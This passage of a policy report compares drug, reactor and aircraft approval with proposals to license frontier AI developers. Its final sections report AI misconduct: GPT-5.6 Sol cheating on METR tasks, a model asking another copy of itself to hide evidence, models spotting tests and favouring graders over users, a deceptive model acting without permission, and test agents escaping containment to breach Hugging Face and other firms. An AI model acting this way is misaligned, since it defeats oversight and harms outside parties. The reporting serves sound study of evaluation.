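The results for patients are less impressive. The study of antibiotic approvals found that the FDA approved 15 new antibiotics under the 2012 programme for serious infections, all through trials designed to show that they were not much worse than existing treatments. Drug-resistant bacteria are the main reason for wanting new antibiotics, but the FDA approved a use specifically for patients with such bacteria for only one of the five kinds of infection the drugs treated. Companies responded to the incentive,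 but often by seeking the approvals that were easiest to get.

### Licensed reactors that nobody built

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let private companies own reactors if they had a federal licence. Under the original procedure, which still exists, a company gets a construction permit before it builds and an operating licence before it runs the plant. An owner could therefore spend billions of dollars and then face a long dispute over permission to operate.

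The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over reactor licensing in 1975, later introduced a combined licence to settle most questions before construction. According to the NRC's *Combined License Applications for New Reactors*, its staff review the applicant's qualifications, the safety of the design and site, environmental effects and operating plans. The applicant also commits to a list of inspections and tests for the finished plant. The plant may run only after the commission finds that it meets the agreed criteria, and the licence's 40-year term starts then. The NRC keeps its own inspectors at operating plants and can order a shutdown.

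An applicant can save time by choosing a design that the NRC has already certified, because the applicant does not have to prove again that the design is safe. Certification alone does not allow anyone to build the reactor. In October 2026, the commission renewed the certification of the AP1000, a large Westinghouse reactor (POWER Magazine, *NRC Updates AP1000 Reactor Design Certification*, 2026).

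The NRC issued combined licences for 14 reactors between 2012 and 2018. The dates below come from the NRC's *Combined License Holders for New Reactors*.

| Site | Reactors | Licence issued | Status in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vogtle, Georgia | 2 | February 2012 | Built, and running since 2023 and 2024 |
| V.C. Summer, South Carolina | 2 | March 2012 | Abandoned half-built in 2017; licences ended in 2019 |
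| Fermi, Michigan | 1 | May 2015 | Not built; licence still in force |
| South Texas Project, Texas | 2 | February 2016 | Not built; licences ended in 2018 |
| Levy, Florida | 2 | October 2016 | Not built; licences ended in 2018 |
| William States Lee, South Carolina | 2 | December 2016 | Not built; licences still in force |
| North Anna, Virginia | 1 | June 2017 | Not built; licence still in force |
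| Turkey Point, Florida | 2 | April 2018 | Not built; licences still in force |

Only two of the 14 reactors produce electricity. The NRC terminated six of the licences, all at their holders' request. Of the 20 applications on the NRC's list as of July 2025, eight had been withdrawn, two suspended and only one denied. Natural gas had become cheap and demand for electricity was growing slowly, so many owners no longer expected a new reactor to be profitable.

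Duke Energy has held its licences for the Lee site for almost ten years without building. Folks (2026), in *Duke Energy Makes a Big Nuclear Power Play*, reports that the company is considering the site again because demand is rising, but has not decided whether to build a large reactor there or several small ones in North Carolina. The licences have kept the option to build at Lee open, and the company has not risked a penalty by waiting.

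Abandoning two partly built reactors at V.C. Summer was expensive, though not because of the licence. The owners had already spent $9 billion, according to States Newsroom's *Decision on potential $2.7B sale of SC nuclear reactors* (2026), and customers of the state-owned partner are still paying off its $3.6 billion share of the debt. The investment firm Brookfield has until March 2028 to decide whether to buy and finish the reactors. Brookfield would need new licences, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Santee Cooper opts to reboot Summer reactor project*, although the earlier approvals should speed up the review.

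### Type certification and the Boeing 737 MAX

An aircraft manufacturer needs a type certificate from the FAA for each new design. The manufacturer and the FAA first agree on which safety rules apply and how the manufacturer will show that the design meets them. The manufacturer then carries out the analyses, ground tests and test flights, and the FAA decides whether the results are good enough. After approval, the manufacturer must report certain failures. The FAA can order owners to make repairs, or it can ground every aircraft of that type.

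*Certified Safe* calls this process remarkably successful, noting that American commercial aviation had only two deaths from 2010 until the paper's publication in 2024. In January 2025 an airliner and an army helicopter collided over Washington, killing 67 people, although the collision did not result from a flaw in the airliner's certified design. The paper's count omits two crashes that did involve such a flaw, because the airlines were foreign.

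The FAA has never had enough engineers to check every part itself, and federal law has long allowed it to delegate checks to private individuals. In 2005 the agency adopted rules that let an approved manufacturer choose which of its employees act on the FAA's behalf. These employees examine the work of the company that pays their salaries.

Boeing used this system for the 737 MAX, a new version of an airliner first certified in 1967. Its engines were larger and placed further forward, which changed how the aircraft handled. Boeing added software called MCAS that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time. In October 2018 and March 2019, false readings caused it to push the nose down repeatedly, and two aircraft crashed, one in Indonesia and one in Ethiopia, killing 346 people.

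The House transportation committee investigated for 18 months and published its final report in September 2020. It found that Boeing had assumed pilots would correct an unwanted activation within about four seconds, but one of the company's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to do so in a simulator and considered the result catastrophic. Some Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the FAA knew of problems and did not tell the agency. In a 2016 company survey, 39 percent of the representatives who replied said they had perceived undue pressure.

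Delegation was only part of the failure. In a January 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group that decided how much training pilots needed. A government examiner might have believed them too. The House committee also found that FAA managers had sometimes overruled their own engineers after Boeing objected. This fits the theory of regulatory capture and suggests that returning the checks to the agency would not have been enough.

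Congress kept delegation but restricted it in December 2020. Manufacturers must now disclose safety-critical information about systems like MCAS, and the FAA must check assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates the related safety findings. The FAA can also limit production. After a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight in January 2024, the agency capped Boeing's production of the aircraft at 38 a month, and it later relaxed the cap.

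### Design rules and performance standards

Drug, reactor and aircraft regulators all have to decide how much of a product's design to prescribe. A regulator can use a design rule or a performance standard, which sets the result a product must achieve and leaves the method to the maker. The FAA uses both for emergency exits. It sets minimum dimensions for each type of exit and requires the manufacturer of a large airliner to show that a full load of passengers can get out within 90 seconds using half the exits.

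Performance standards give engineers more freedom, but they are only as reliable as the test or calculation behind them. Under the FAA's rules, a failure that would cause a catastrophe must be extremely improbable, which its guidance puts at about one in a billion flight hours. Boeing rated an MCAS failure as less severe, partly because it assumed pilots would react quickly, and that rating made it easier to justify using a single sensor. A design rule requiring MCAS to compare two sensors would have been cruder, but Boeing could not have met it by making an optimistic assumption about pilots.

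Design rules become a burden when technology changes. The NRC wrote many of its rules for reactors cooled by ordinary water. One rule limits how hot the metal casing around the fuel may get in an accident, which makes little sense for a reactor with a different kind of fuel. The developer of such a reactor has to seek exemptions or persuade the NRC to accept another way of showing that the design is safe. The NRC cannot test a full-sized plant by causing a meltdown, so it relies heavily on calculations and tests of components.

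The FDA comes closest to a pure performance standard for the product itself. It regulates manufacturing in detail, but it does not tell a company which molecule to develop. It can approve a drug even if nobody knows how the drug works, because a trial measures what happens to hundreds or thousands of patients. *Certified Safe*, which proposes adapting the FAA's process to frontier AI, lists writing a complete set of requirements and designing reliable experiments to test them among the main obstacles.

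## Proposals to license software engineers and AI developers, 1998 to 2025

Aircraft engineers can check a new design against requirements that regulators have refined for decades. When Texas began licensing software engineers in 1998, critics objected that software had no comparable body of knowledge to test people on. Critics raised much the same objection in 2023, when companies, senators and researchers began proposing licences for AI developers.

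### Texas licenses software engineers

In June 1998 the Texas Board of Professional Engineers recognised software engineering as a branch of engineering in which it could issue licences. According to *A Rice University Perspective on Software Engineering Licensing*, the board expected this to improve how programmers were educated and how they worked. The board also acted because Texas law restricted who could call their work engineering. "Software engineer" had become a common job title, and the board worried that the restriction would burden people who used it.

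Few people applied. In May 2002 the board's website listed 44 licensed engineers who specialised in software, at employers including IBM, Motorola and the US Air Force. Other programmers went on writing software without a licence, so the Texas licence seems to have worked more like certification.

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), an international society of computer scientists, opposed licensing. In 2000 it withdrew from a project to define software engineering's core knowledge because its council thought the project was becoming a way to support the Texas licence. The council considered the field too immature for licensing. A student project at Stanford University (2010) quotes the ACM's warning that a licence would create "a false sense of security". Clients would assume that licence holders could write reliable software, when no examination could yet identify people who could.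 The project also quotes Robert Lief of the company AdaMed, who guessed that strict criteria might put 90 percent of software professionals out of work.

Supporters of licensing wrote an exam for software engineers. The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) helped develop it with the Texas board and two bodies that represent electrical and computer engineers, according to NSPE's *NCEES Ends Software Engineering PE Exam* (2018). The National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying (NCEES) first offered it in 2013. Only 81 candidates took it in the first five sittings, and 19 registered for the sixth, in April 2018. NCEES dropped the exam after April 2019.

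IEEE-USA, which helped develop the exam, points out that candidates first had to pass a general engineering exam, for which many competent software engineers had the wrong background. But the numbers were probably low mainly because few jobs required the licence. The exam's failure therefore suggests that programmers saw little value in an optional credential. It is much weaker evidence about a compulsory licence, such as one for people who write the software in medical devices.

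### Making AI engineering a profession

In *AI's Hippocratic Oath* (2024), the law professor Chinmayi Sharma proposed requiring AI engineers to hold a licence to build commercial AI products. The profession would write technical standards for particular fields and discipline its members. Engineers who fell below its standards could face malpractice claims, as doctors do.

Sharma wants to move control over design from companies to engineers. A company can now replace an engineer who objects to an unsafe product. If everyone qualified for the job had to follow the same professional code, the replacement ought to object too. The licence would therefore strengthen engineers' freedom to refuse, and nothing in the proposal would oblige them to build a particular system.

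The ACM's objection applies to AI too, since AI methods change even faster than software did in 1998. Sharma expects a licensed profession to develop the standards, whereas the ACM thought the knowledge had to come first. The history of American medicine gives Sharma's view some support, because states licensed doctors when many doctors still believed in bloodletting, and medical education improved later. But a self-governing profession could favour its own members, as medical boards often did.

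It would also be hard to decide which engineer was responsible for a failure. One engineer can take responsibility for a bridge's drawings, but hundreds of people may work on a frontier model, and it may acquire a dangerous capability in training that none of them intended. Most other proposals avoid this problem by licensing the company, the model or both.

### Licences for companies and models

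Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, testified before a Senate subcommittee on May 16, 2023, six months after the company released ChatGPT. He recommended "a new agency that licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke licences. The agency would set safety tests, such as one for whether a model could copy itself and escape onto the internet, and independent auditors would check the results. Altman thought that computing power would be the easiest basis for deciding which models to cover, but that measured capabilities would be a better one. Christina Montgomery of IBM, who testified alongside him, wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of AI instead.

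Altman later changed his position. In May 2025 he told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before companies released powerful models would be disastrous for America's lead in AI.

Anderljung and colleagues published their proposal two months after Altman's first testimony. The 24 authors included employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, though not all of them endorsed every claim. They described separate licences for deployment and development, either of which could attach to the company or to the activity. To get and keep a deployment licence, a developer would have to:

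- assess the model for dangerous capabilities and for how well people can control it
- let outside experts examine it
- restrict its release according to the risks found
- repeat the assessment when important new information appears.

A development licence would cover work before release, including the security of the model's weights. Anderljung and colleagues presented licensing as the strictest of several options. Under a less strict option, an authority would respond to breaches of safety rules by publicising them, fining the company or barring it from the market. A licence makes more sense when even the first serious breach could do unacceptable damage.

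In September 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, published a short framework for legislation. An independent body would license companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or AI for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition. The second category is broader than frontier AI, since a facial recognition system can be small and cheap. *Certified Safe* quotes the framework as making licences conditional on developers maintaining programmes for risk management, testing before deployment, data governance and incident reporting. The framework did not specify which test results should lead to a refusal, although a company could conceivably have all four programmes and still want to release a dangerous model.

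The policy analyst Smith (2024), in *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, suggested that licensing could start even earlier, with the data centre. In his example, Microsoft would need a licence for a data centre suitable for frontier training, and OpenAI would need one licence to train a model there and another to release it. Alternatively, the government could require only a deployment licence but make it depend on how the developer had trained the model. This would reduce the number of applications, but a developer might learn only after an expensive training run that it had broken a condition. Owners of early nuclear reactors faced a similar risk when they had to build a plant before getting permission to run it.

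### The gates in *Certified Safe*

The most detailed of these plans is *Certified Safe*, in which Cole Salvador adapts aircraft type certification to AI models. His plan would create a "Federal AI Administration" within the Department of Energy to review any model whose developer planned to train it with more than 10²⁶ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). Salvador took this threshold from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump later revoked. No known model had exceeded it when Salvador was writing in 2024. The agency could also review a slightly smaller model if its design was unusual.

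A developer would have to pass four gates:

1. While planning the model, it reports how much computing power it expects to use. A project below the threshold normally needs no further approval.
2. Before training, it applies for authorisation to train.
3. Around the end of training, it submits the finished model. By then the agency and the developer must have agreed on a list of safety requirements and a plan of experiments to test them.
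4. Before release, it shows that the model meets every requirement.

The application to train would contain the model's full design, its training data and the planned schedule. The developer would also have to predict the model's test scores at several points during training, with a margin of error for each. These predictions would determine how strong the safety measures and the data centre's security had to be.

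During training, the agency would compare the model's scores with the predictions. A developer whose model scored outside the margins would have to revise its forecasts and perhaps improve its security. If a model matched the best in the world a third of the way through training, the agency could stop the run. Developers would have a reason to forecast honestly, because a high forecast would require expensive precautions and a low one could lead to a pause.

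After training, the developer would run the agreed experiments. Some requirements would be too general to check with a single test, so the developer would have to combine several kinds of evidence into a safety case, a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The agency would have full access to the model and would repeat a sample of the experiments, preferably without telling the developer in advance which ones.

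If the model failed a requirement, the developer could offer more evidence, change the model or ask to release it more narrowly. For instance, a model that only a company's own trusted staff could use might face fewer requirements about bias. The approval would list the permitted forms of deployment, and any other would be illegal. The developer would still have to report incidents, repeat some tests and admit inspectors, and the agency could fine it or withdraw the approval.

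Salvador's plan explains in detail how an agency would make its decisions, but it leaves the hardest part, the standard of safety, for the agency to work out. He wants AI safety requirements to be as specific and measurable as possible, but he accepts that the early ones may have to be more like general principles. US aviation rules, by comparison, require emergency lighting to last at least ten minutes after a landing.

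### ControlAI's licences and bans

The campaign group ControlAI wants a stricter system. ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, part of its 2025 campaign, proposes turning the US government's AI Safety Institute into an independent regulator that issues three kinds of licence:

- A training licence would cover models that use more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of Salvador's threshold. Applicants would have to submit plans for reducing risk and for shutting down a system that became too dangerous.
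- A compute licence would cover data centres that can perform more than 10¹⁷ operations a second. They would have to track their hardware and verify who their customers are.
- An application licence would cover companies that build products on a licensed model. They would have to declare the purpose and the economic sector, and products similar to approved ones would get automatic approval.

The data centre threshold is low enough for about 100 of Nvidia's H100 chips to reach it. At the price of $30,000 each given in *Certified Safe*, they would cost about $3 million. A centre of that size would need more than three years at full speed to perform 10²⁵ operations, so the rule would cover many data centres that could not realistically train a covered model on their own. But the rule would also make it harder to evade the training licence by splitting the work among several sites.

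ControlAI combines these licences with bans that apply to models of any size. Developers could not build AI that surpasses human intelligence in general tasks or escapes the environment they run it in, and they could not use AI to improve other AI. Taken literally, the last ban would forbid using one model to grade another's answers during training, which was already common practice. In a version for other countries, ControlAI says the regulator could punish violations by revoking licences, deleting the AI systems and prosecuting developers.

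### What a licensee would have to build

None of these proposals would force a company or an engineer to build an AI system, or require a licence holder to supply the government. All of them would let a developer abandon a project. They differ much more in how far they prescribe the design of a system that someone chooses to build.

| Proposal | What needs permission | Threshold | Influence on design |
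|---|---|---|---|
| Sharma | Engineers' work on commercial AI products | Any commercial product | Professional standards for each field |
| Altman, 2023 | Developing and releasing powerful models | Capability or computing power, with no figure | Models must pass tests for dangerous capabilities |
| Blumenthal and Hawley | Companies that develop AI | General-purpose models like GPT-4, or high-risk uses | Little, since the conditions mostly concern how the company is run |
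| Anderljung and colleagues | Release, and possibly development | Models that could be severely dangerous, with the exact line left open | Safeguards that match the risk, and possibly no large jumps in capability between generations |
| Smith | Data centres, training and release | Frontier models, with no figure | Secure hardware, and fixes for problems found in testing |
| *Certified Safe* | Each large training run and release | 10²⁶ operations | A list of requirements for each model, mostly as measurable results |
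| ControlAI | Training, data centres and applications | 10²⁵ operations, or 10¹⁷ a second for data centres | Shutdown procedures, hardware tracking and banned capabilities |

A developer that wanted a licence might still have to build a good deal besides the model, such as tests, monitoring tools and a way to shut the model down.

Most of these plans rely on performance standards rather than design rules. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of a design rule that would require developers to fine-tune models using reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that rewards answers people prefer. Compliance would be easy to check, but the rule would keep developers using that method even after someone found a safer one.

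### No agreed standard of safety

Guha, Lawrence and colleagues argue in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (2024) that many proposals for AI regulation, including licensing, may not be technically or institutionally feasible. A regulator cannot award licences fairly without an agreed way to measure safety and staff who can apply it. Supporters of licensing largely concede that measuring safety is still a problem. Smith wrote that the science of AI evaluation was "very much in its infancy", and Anderljung and colleagues warned that acting too early could lock in bad rules.

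The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that better tests would solve the problem. In *AI Safety Is Not a Model Property* (2024), they argue that whether an output is harmful usually depends on facts the model does not have. For example, a fraudster who wants a phishing email can ask for an ordinary business message and add the malicious link afterwards. An examiner who looks only at the model cannot tell whether people will use it honestly.

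Regulators can partly address this problem by licensing a model for a particular kind of deployment, as *Certified Safe* proposes, and by requiring monitoring after release. A developer that runs its own service can look for suspicious patterns across many requests. But the regulator must then judge how well the company operates as well as what the model can do. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is also weaker for a few extreme capabilities. If a model could guide a novice through making a biological weapon, for instance, a regulator would have good reason to restrict it whatever most users intended.

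Schuett and colleagues suggest starting with broad principles, such as a duty to keep systems safe and secure, and writing more specific rules as knowledge improves. Regulators would closely monitor how each company met the principles. This approach assumes that officials can judge whether a company's precautions are adequate before they can write detailed rules. That seems plausible, because it is often easier to spot a gap in someone else's plan than to write a good one. But relying on broad principles would make licensing decisions harder to predict, and a rejected company would find it harder to show that the agency had treated it unfairly.

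### Protecting the companies already in the market

Guha and colleagues also warn that licensing could concentrate AI development in large companies. Occupational licensing often protects people already in the trade, and the best-known early supporter of an AI licence ran one of the leading developers. In *Licensing Is Neither Feasible nor Effective for Addressing AI Risks* (2023), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that this concentration would itself be dangerous, because a single flaw could affect thousands of products if they all depended on two or three models.

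*Certified Safe* treats the burden on small companies as an easy problem. Training a frontier model already cost more than $100 million in 2024, which kept most companies out even without a licence requirement. The government could subsidise the few new entrants, as Anderljung and colleagues also suggest. However, this answer works only if the threshold still exempts small developers in future. Salvador also reports that drug companies with more products tend to get faster approvals and face lighter demands for evidence, so experience could give the largest AI developers an advantage even if everyone could afford to apply.

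Both Salvador and ControlAI suggest that fees from developers could help pay for the regulator. Fees provided $2.4 billion of the $4.6 billion that the FDA budgeted for the safety of medical products in 2024. An AI regulator might be more vulnerable than the FDA to pressure from the companies that fund it, because fewer companies would pay fees and one large developer could provide much of its income.

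### Models that anyone can download

A licence gives a regulator little control over a model once its weights are public. Jason Matheny, the head of the research organisation RAND, supported licensing in 2023 and told senators that the government should be able to stop companies from freely sharing the most capable models. Narayanan and Kapoor think such a policy would fail, because people who want to misuse AI will not apply for a licence and could get a capable model elsewhere. They would rather strengthen defences against misuse, for example by making computer systems harder to attack.

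*Certified Safe* proposes a partial answer: testing a model under the conditions in which people will use it. If a developer wants to publish the weights, the examiners should try to remove the model's safeguards by retraining it, as any outsider could. A model might therefore qualify for release as an online service but not for download. This could prevent or delay a domestic company from publishing a dangerous model, but it would not affect models that are already public or foreign developers that publish weights without asking for permission.

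The case for a licence depends partly on how far licensed developers are ahead of everyone else. If a few companies develop the most dangerous capabilities first and keep their model weights private, a licence could give defenders time to prepare. But if anyone can already download comparable models, a licence mostly restricts law-abiding developers.

### Thresholds that go out of date

A threshold based on computing power becomes less useful as training gets more efficient. Salvador cites estimates that the amount of computing needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months, while the amount a dollar can buy doubles about every two years. The first trend makes a given capability about 2.8 times cheaper each year and the second makes it 1.4 times cheaper. Together they reduce the cost by a factor of about four:

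cost after *t* years = original cost ÷ 4ᵗ

At that rate, a model that cost $150 million to train in 2024 would cost about $600,000 to match in 2028. *Certified Safe* similarly forecasts a cost of $1 million by 2028 and less than $100,000 before 2030. Between 2024 and 2028, the computing needed would fall from 10²⁶ operations to about 1.6 × 10²⁴, also well below ControlAI's threshold. These figures assume that both trends continue, but even much slower progress would eventually create the same problem.

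The regulator would want to raise the threshold to avoid reviewing hundreds of cheap models, but also to lower it to catch small but dangerous ones. Salvador suggests several thresholds, requiring only reporting at the lowest and full certification at the highest. Anderljung and colleagues want regulators to consider a model's capabilities as well as its size, which would help with cases like o1-mini. ControlAI would let an expert board revise the thresholds. These proposals would make the system more adaptable, but they would not stop dangerous capabilities from becoming cheap. A regulator that tried to license everyone who could afford to develop them might eventually have to supervise thousands of developers.

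### An FDA for AI

The comparison between AI regulation and drug approval predates ChatGPT. In *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017), the lawyer Andrew Tutt proposed a federal agency to review some algorithms before they reached the market. Supporters of the idea particularly like the FDA's control over who may sell a drug. *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), by Anna Lenhart and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, calls this control "a big stick" because a company that wants to sell a drug has to give the agency the information it asks for.

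The political scientist Daniel Carpenter, a leading historian of the FDA, and Carson Ezell examined the comparison in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). They found that a simple copy of drug approval would fit frontier AI badly in several ways:

- A drug has a fixed formula, while developers keep changing their models and other companies build new products on top of them.
- Researchers who run a drug trial know roughly what kinds of harm to look for. Nobody can list all the ways a new AI model might cause harm, or say how likely each one is.
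- A drug mostly harms the people who take it, while harm from an AI system may spread to people who never used it.
- A drug usually has one manufacturer that answers for it, while several companies may share responsibility for an AI product.

Some of these problems have practical solutions. *Certified Safe* would require developers to tell the agency about changes to an approved model and repeat some of the tests. ControlAI's separate licences for data centres, developers and applications would divide responsibility among the companies involved. Aircraft certification may also be a better model than drug approval, because the FAA already writes special conditions for unusual designs, including 32 for the Airbus A380.

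The uncertainty about harm is more serious. Carpenter and Ezell warn that regulators may assume future harms will be no worse than past ones, and Salvador shares this worry. Still, Carpenter and Ezell do not reject approval regulation altogether. They think governments could learn from less demanding rules and better tests before deciding whether to adopt it. They also think developers would probably test their models more thoroughly if they had to convince a regulator.

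Delay is another obstacle. The FDA's median review time for new drugs fell from 32.5 months in 1980 to 11 months in 2022. But Salvador estimates that no AI developer's lead over its rivals lasts longer than a year, so even an 11-month review could use up nearly all of it. He would save time by having officials plan the tests while the model is still training and check each result as it arrives, but he doubts that the delay can be made short enough without weakening the review.

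## What examiners can verify about frontier AI

A quicker review helps only if the examiner can tell a dangerous model from a safe one. An examiner could check a model's capabilities, its behaviour, and how well its developer is run. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) divides existing evaluations in much the same way. To test capabilities, the examiner sets tasks and marks the answers, as a medical board does for new doctors. To check the company, officials read records and watch whether staff follow procedures, as they would in a hospital inspection. Checking behaviour requires both approaches, because a model may behave differently when nobody seems to be testing it.

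Unlike a candidate for a medical licence, who wants the highest possible mark, an AI developer passes a test for dangerous capabilities when its model scores low. The developer therefore benefits from a weak test, so the examiner has to find out how well the model can do when given every reasonable advantage.

### One model, several scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions. To play them, a model needs a harness, which is software that shows it the game state, carries out its moves and manages its memory. In September 2026, ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses.

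The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it saves. Astra's best score with it was 62.7 percent. The Provider Adapter harness uses features OpenAI designed for its own models, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations. With that harness, Astra scored 99.9 percent, and the run cost about $19,000 instead of $26,000, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. With the Standard harness and low reasoning effort, Astra scored 17.5 percent.

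The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 96.7 percent in OpenAI's harness even with its reasoning effort set to "none". News reports, including The Next Web's own, had compared Astra's 99.9 percent with 7.8 percent for an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, although the two scores came from different harnesses. OpenAI already knew how much the harness mattered, because in July it had published *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), about the effect of the same two features on GPT-5.6 Sol's scores.

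ARC Prize reports both results because the Standard harness gives a fair comparison between companies, while the other harness shows what a model can do with the tools its maker built for it. A licensing authority mostly needs the second result, since customers and thieves will use the best tools they can get. Even that result could go out of date if someone built a better harness after the authority granted the licence. The games are harmless, and tests of hacking or biology may depend less on the harness. But if an authority had set the threshold at 80 percent on this test, its choice of harness would have decided whether Astra passed.

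The scoring rules can matter just as much. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon. This is the length of task that the model completes half the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. In June METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same harness. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden code that described the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

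| How METR treated cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* compares them to a bathroom scale that shows 130 pounds when someone is barefoot and more than 3,000 when they wear boots. None of the three rules is obviously right for a safety examination. Counting cheating as failure shows an employer how much the model can do without cheating, but finding hidden code could be a dangerous skill in its own right.

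METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol's ability to improve AI was below the level that OpenAI's safety rules class as critical. It based this partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and partly on other test scores, which OpenAI supplied. The conclusion may well be right, but an authority that reached it the same way would rely on the applicant for some of the evidence.

OpenAI has since proposed a different measure. Its *People must remain in control of the future* (November 30, 2026) proposed shared safety standards for the industry, under which companies would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before their models passed set levels of capability. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI wants to define those levels mainly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next part of a text,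 alongside other evaluations. Perplexity does not depend on a harness or on whether the model cheats. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that the values are hard to compare between companies and miss improvements from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI also calculated its published values with internal code, so outsiders cannot verify them.

### Models that recognise a test

A capability test can be enough to clear a weak model. According to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), a developer can argue that such a model is unable to cause a catastrophe. For a much more capable model, the developer has to show that its safeguards work or that the model will not use its abilities to cause catastrophic harm, so the examiner must predict how the model will behave.

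In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, published a joint study of training intended to stop models from secretly acting against their instructions. The training reduced the rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 model from 13 percent to 0.4 percent. However, models wrote more often after the training, in their reasoning before answering, that they were being tested. The researchers found evidence that recognising a test made covert actions less likely, so they could not rule out that increased recognition explained part of the improvement.

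Later training may make the problem worse. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) mentions further joint work with OpenAI, which found that as reinforcement learning continues, models can increasingly favour satisfying a grader over doing what the user asked. Such a model would tend to do well in an examination whether or not it behaved well elsewhere.

METR also saw GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about the test environment. In some incidents that OpenAI shared with METR, the model tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour. METR was somewhat reassured that the misbehaviour was so obvious, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. METR might worry more if a future model showed much less misbehaviour, since that model could have learned to avoid detection. METR thinks a test before release cannot settle whether a model has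 learned this without deep access to the company's internal systems.

Behaviour tests catch some problems. In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after its own tests found the model was more deceptive than its predecessor. It did not always tell users truthfully what it had done, and it sometimes carried out tasks without asking permission, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. An authority could have found the same faults with the same tests. But a failed behaviour test is stronger evidence than a pass, because a model gains little by appearing worse than it is on a test of this kind.

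It is also unclear how far a good result carries over to ordinary use. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people might lose control of AI, told NPR that test results may reveal little about other settings. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford University, said the results become less accurate as testers move from a single model to several agents working together. Agents are AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, using tools such as a web browser.

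### When the test itself causes harm

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had also escaped a test and breached three companies, as Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* notes. Jefferson Public Radio's *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) describes a series of such attacks on business and government websites during tests that year. In September, another OpenAI agent got through a gap in the company's internet restrictions during training and questioned a public chatbot.

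California sued OpenAI in November. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The figure of 80 is an allegation in a lawsuit, and the incidents may vary greatly in seriousness.

These incidents happened before release, so a licence required only for release would not have prevented them. They strengthen the case for checking how a company contains its models during training and testing. A government examiner who tested a dangerous model would need equally good containment, because the testing could otherwise cause the harm that licensing is meant to prevent.

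OpenAI now thinks developers should train frontier models with no live internet access, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). OpenAI also has its strongest models repeatedly try to escape, so that staff can find weaknesses in the containment. Removing internet access makes testing safer but probably less realistic. Customers will connect the model to the internet, and a model that finds itself cut off may be more likely to guess that it is in a test.

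### What a test with known errors would let through

Suppose 5 percent of the models submitted to an authority are dangerous, and the authority's test catches 80 percent of those but wrongly flags 10 percent of the safe ones. Out of 1,000 models, 50 would be dangerous and 950 safe. The table compares this test with a weaker one that catches only 40 percent of dangerous models.

| | Catches 80% | Catches 40% |
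|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models blocked | 40 | 20 |
| Dangerous models passed | 10 | 30 |
| Safe models blocked | 95 | 95 |
| Safe models passed | 855 | 855 |
| Share of passed models that are dangerous | 1.2% | 3.4% |
| Share of blocked models that are dangerous | 30% | 17% |

In general, if *p* is the share of models that are dangerous, *c* the share of those that the test catches, and *f* the share of safe models that it wrongly flags:

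dangerous share of passed models = *p*(1 − *c*) ÷ [*p*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)]

With no test, 5 percent of released models would be dangerous, so even the weak test helps a little. But 70 percent of the models that the better test blocks are safe, because there are 19 safe models for every dangerous one. A small error rate on safe models therefore blocks more models than a high detection rate on dangerous ones. An authority should treat a failed test as a reason to investigate, and a refused developer needs some way to challenge the result.

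A better test could catch fewer dangerous models than a weaker one if models recognise it. If half of the dangerous models recognise the test and behave well enough to pass, a test that catches 80 percent of the others catches only 40 percent overall. The authority would see fewer failures and might conclude that models had become safer.

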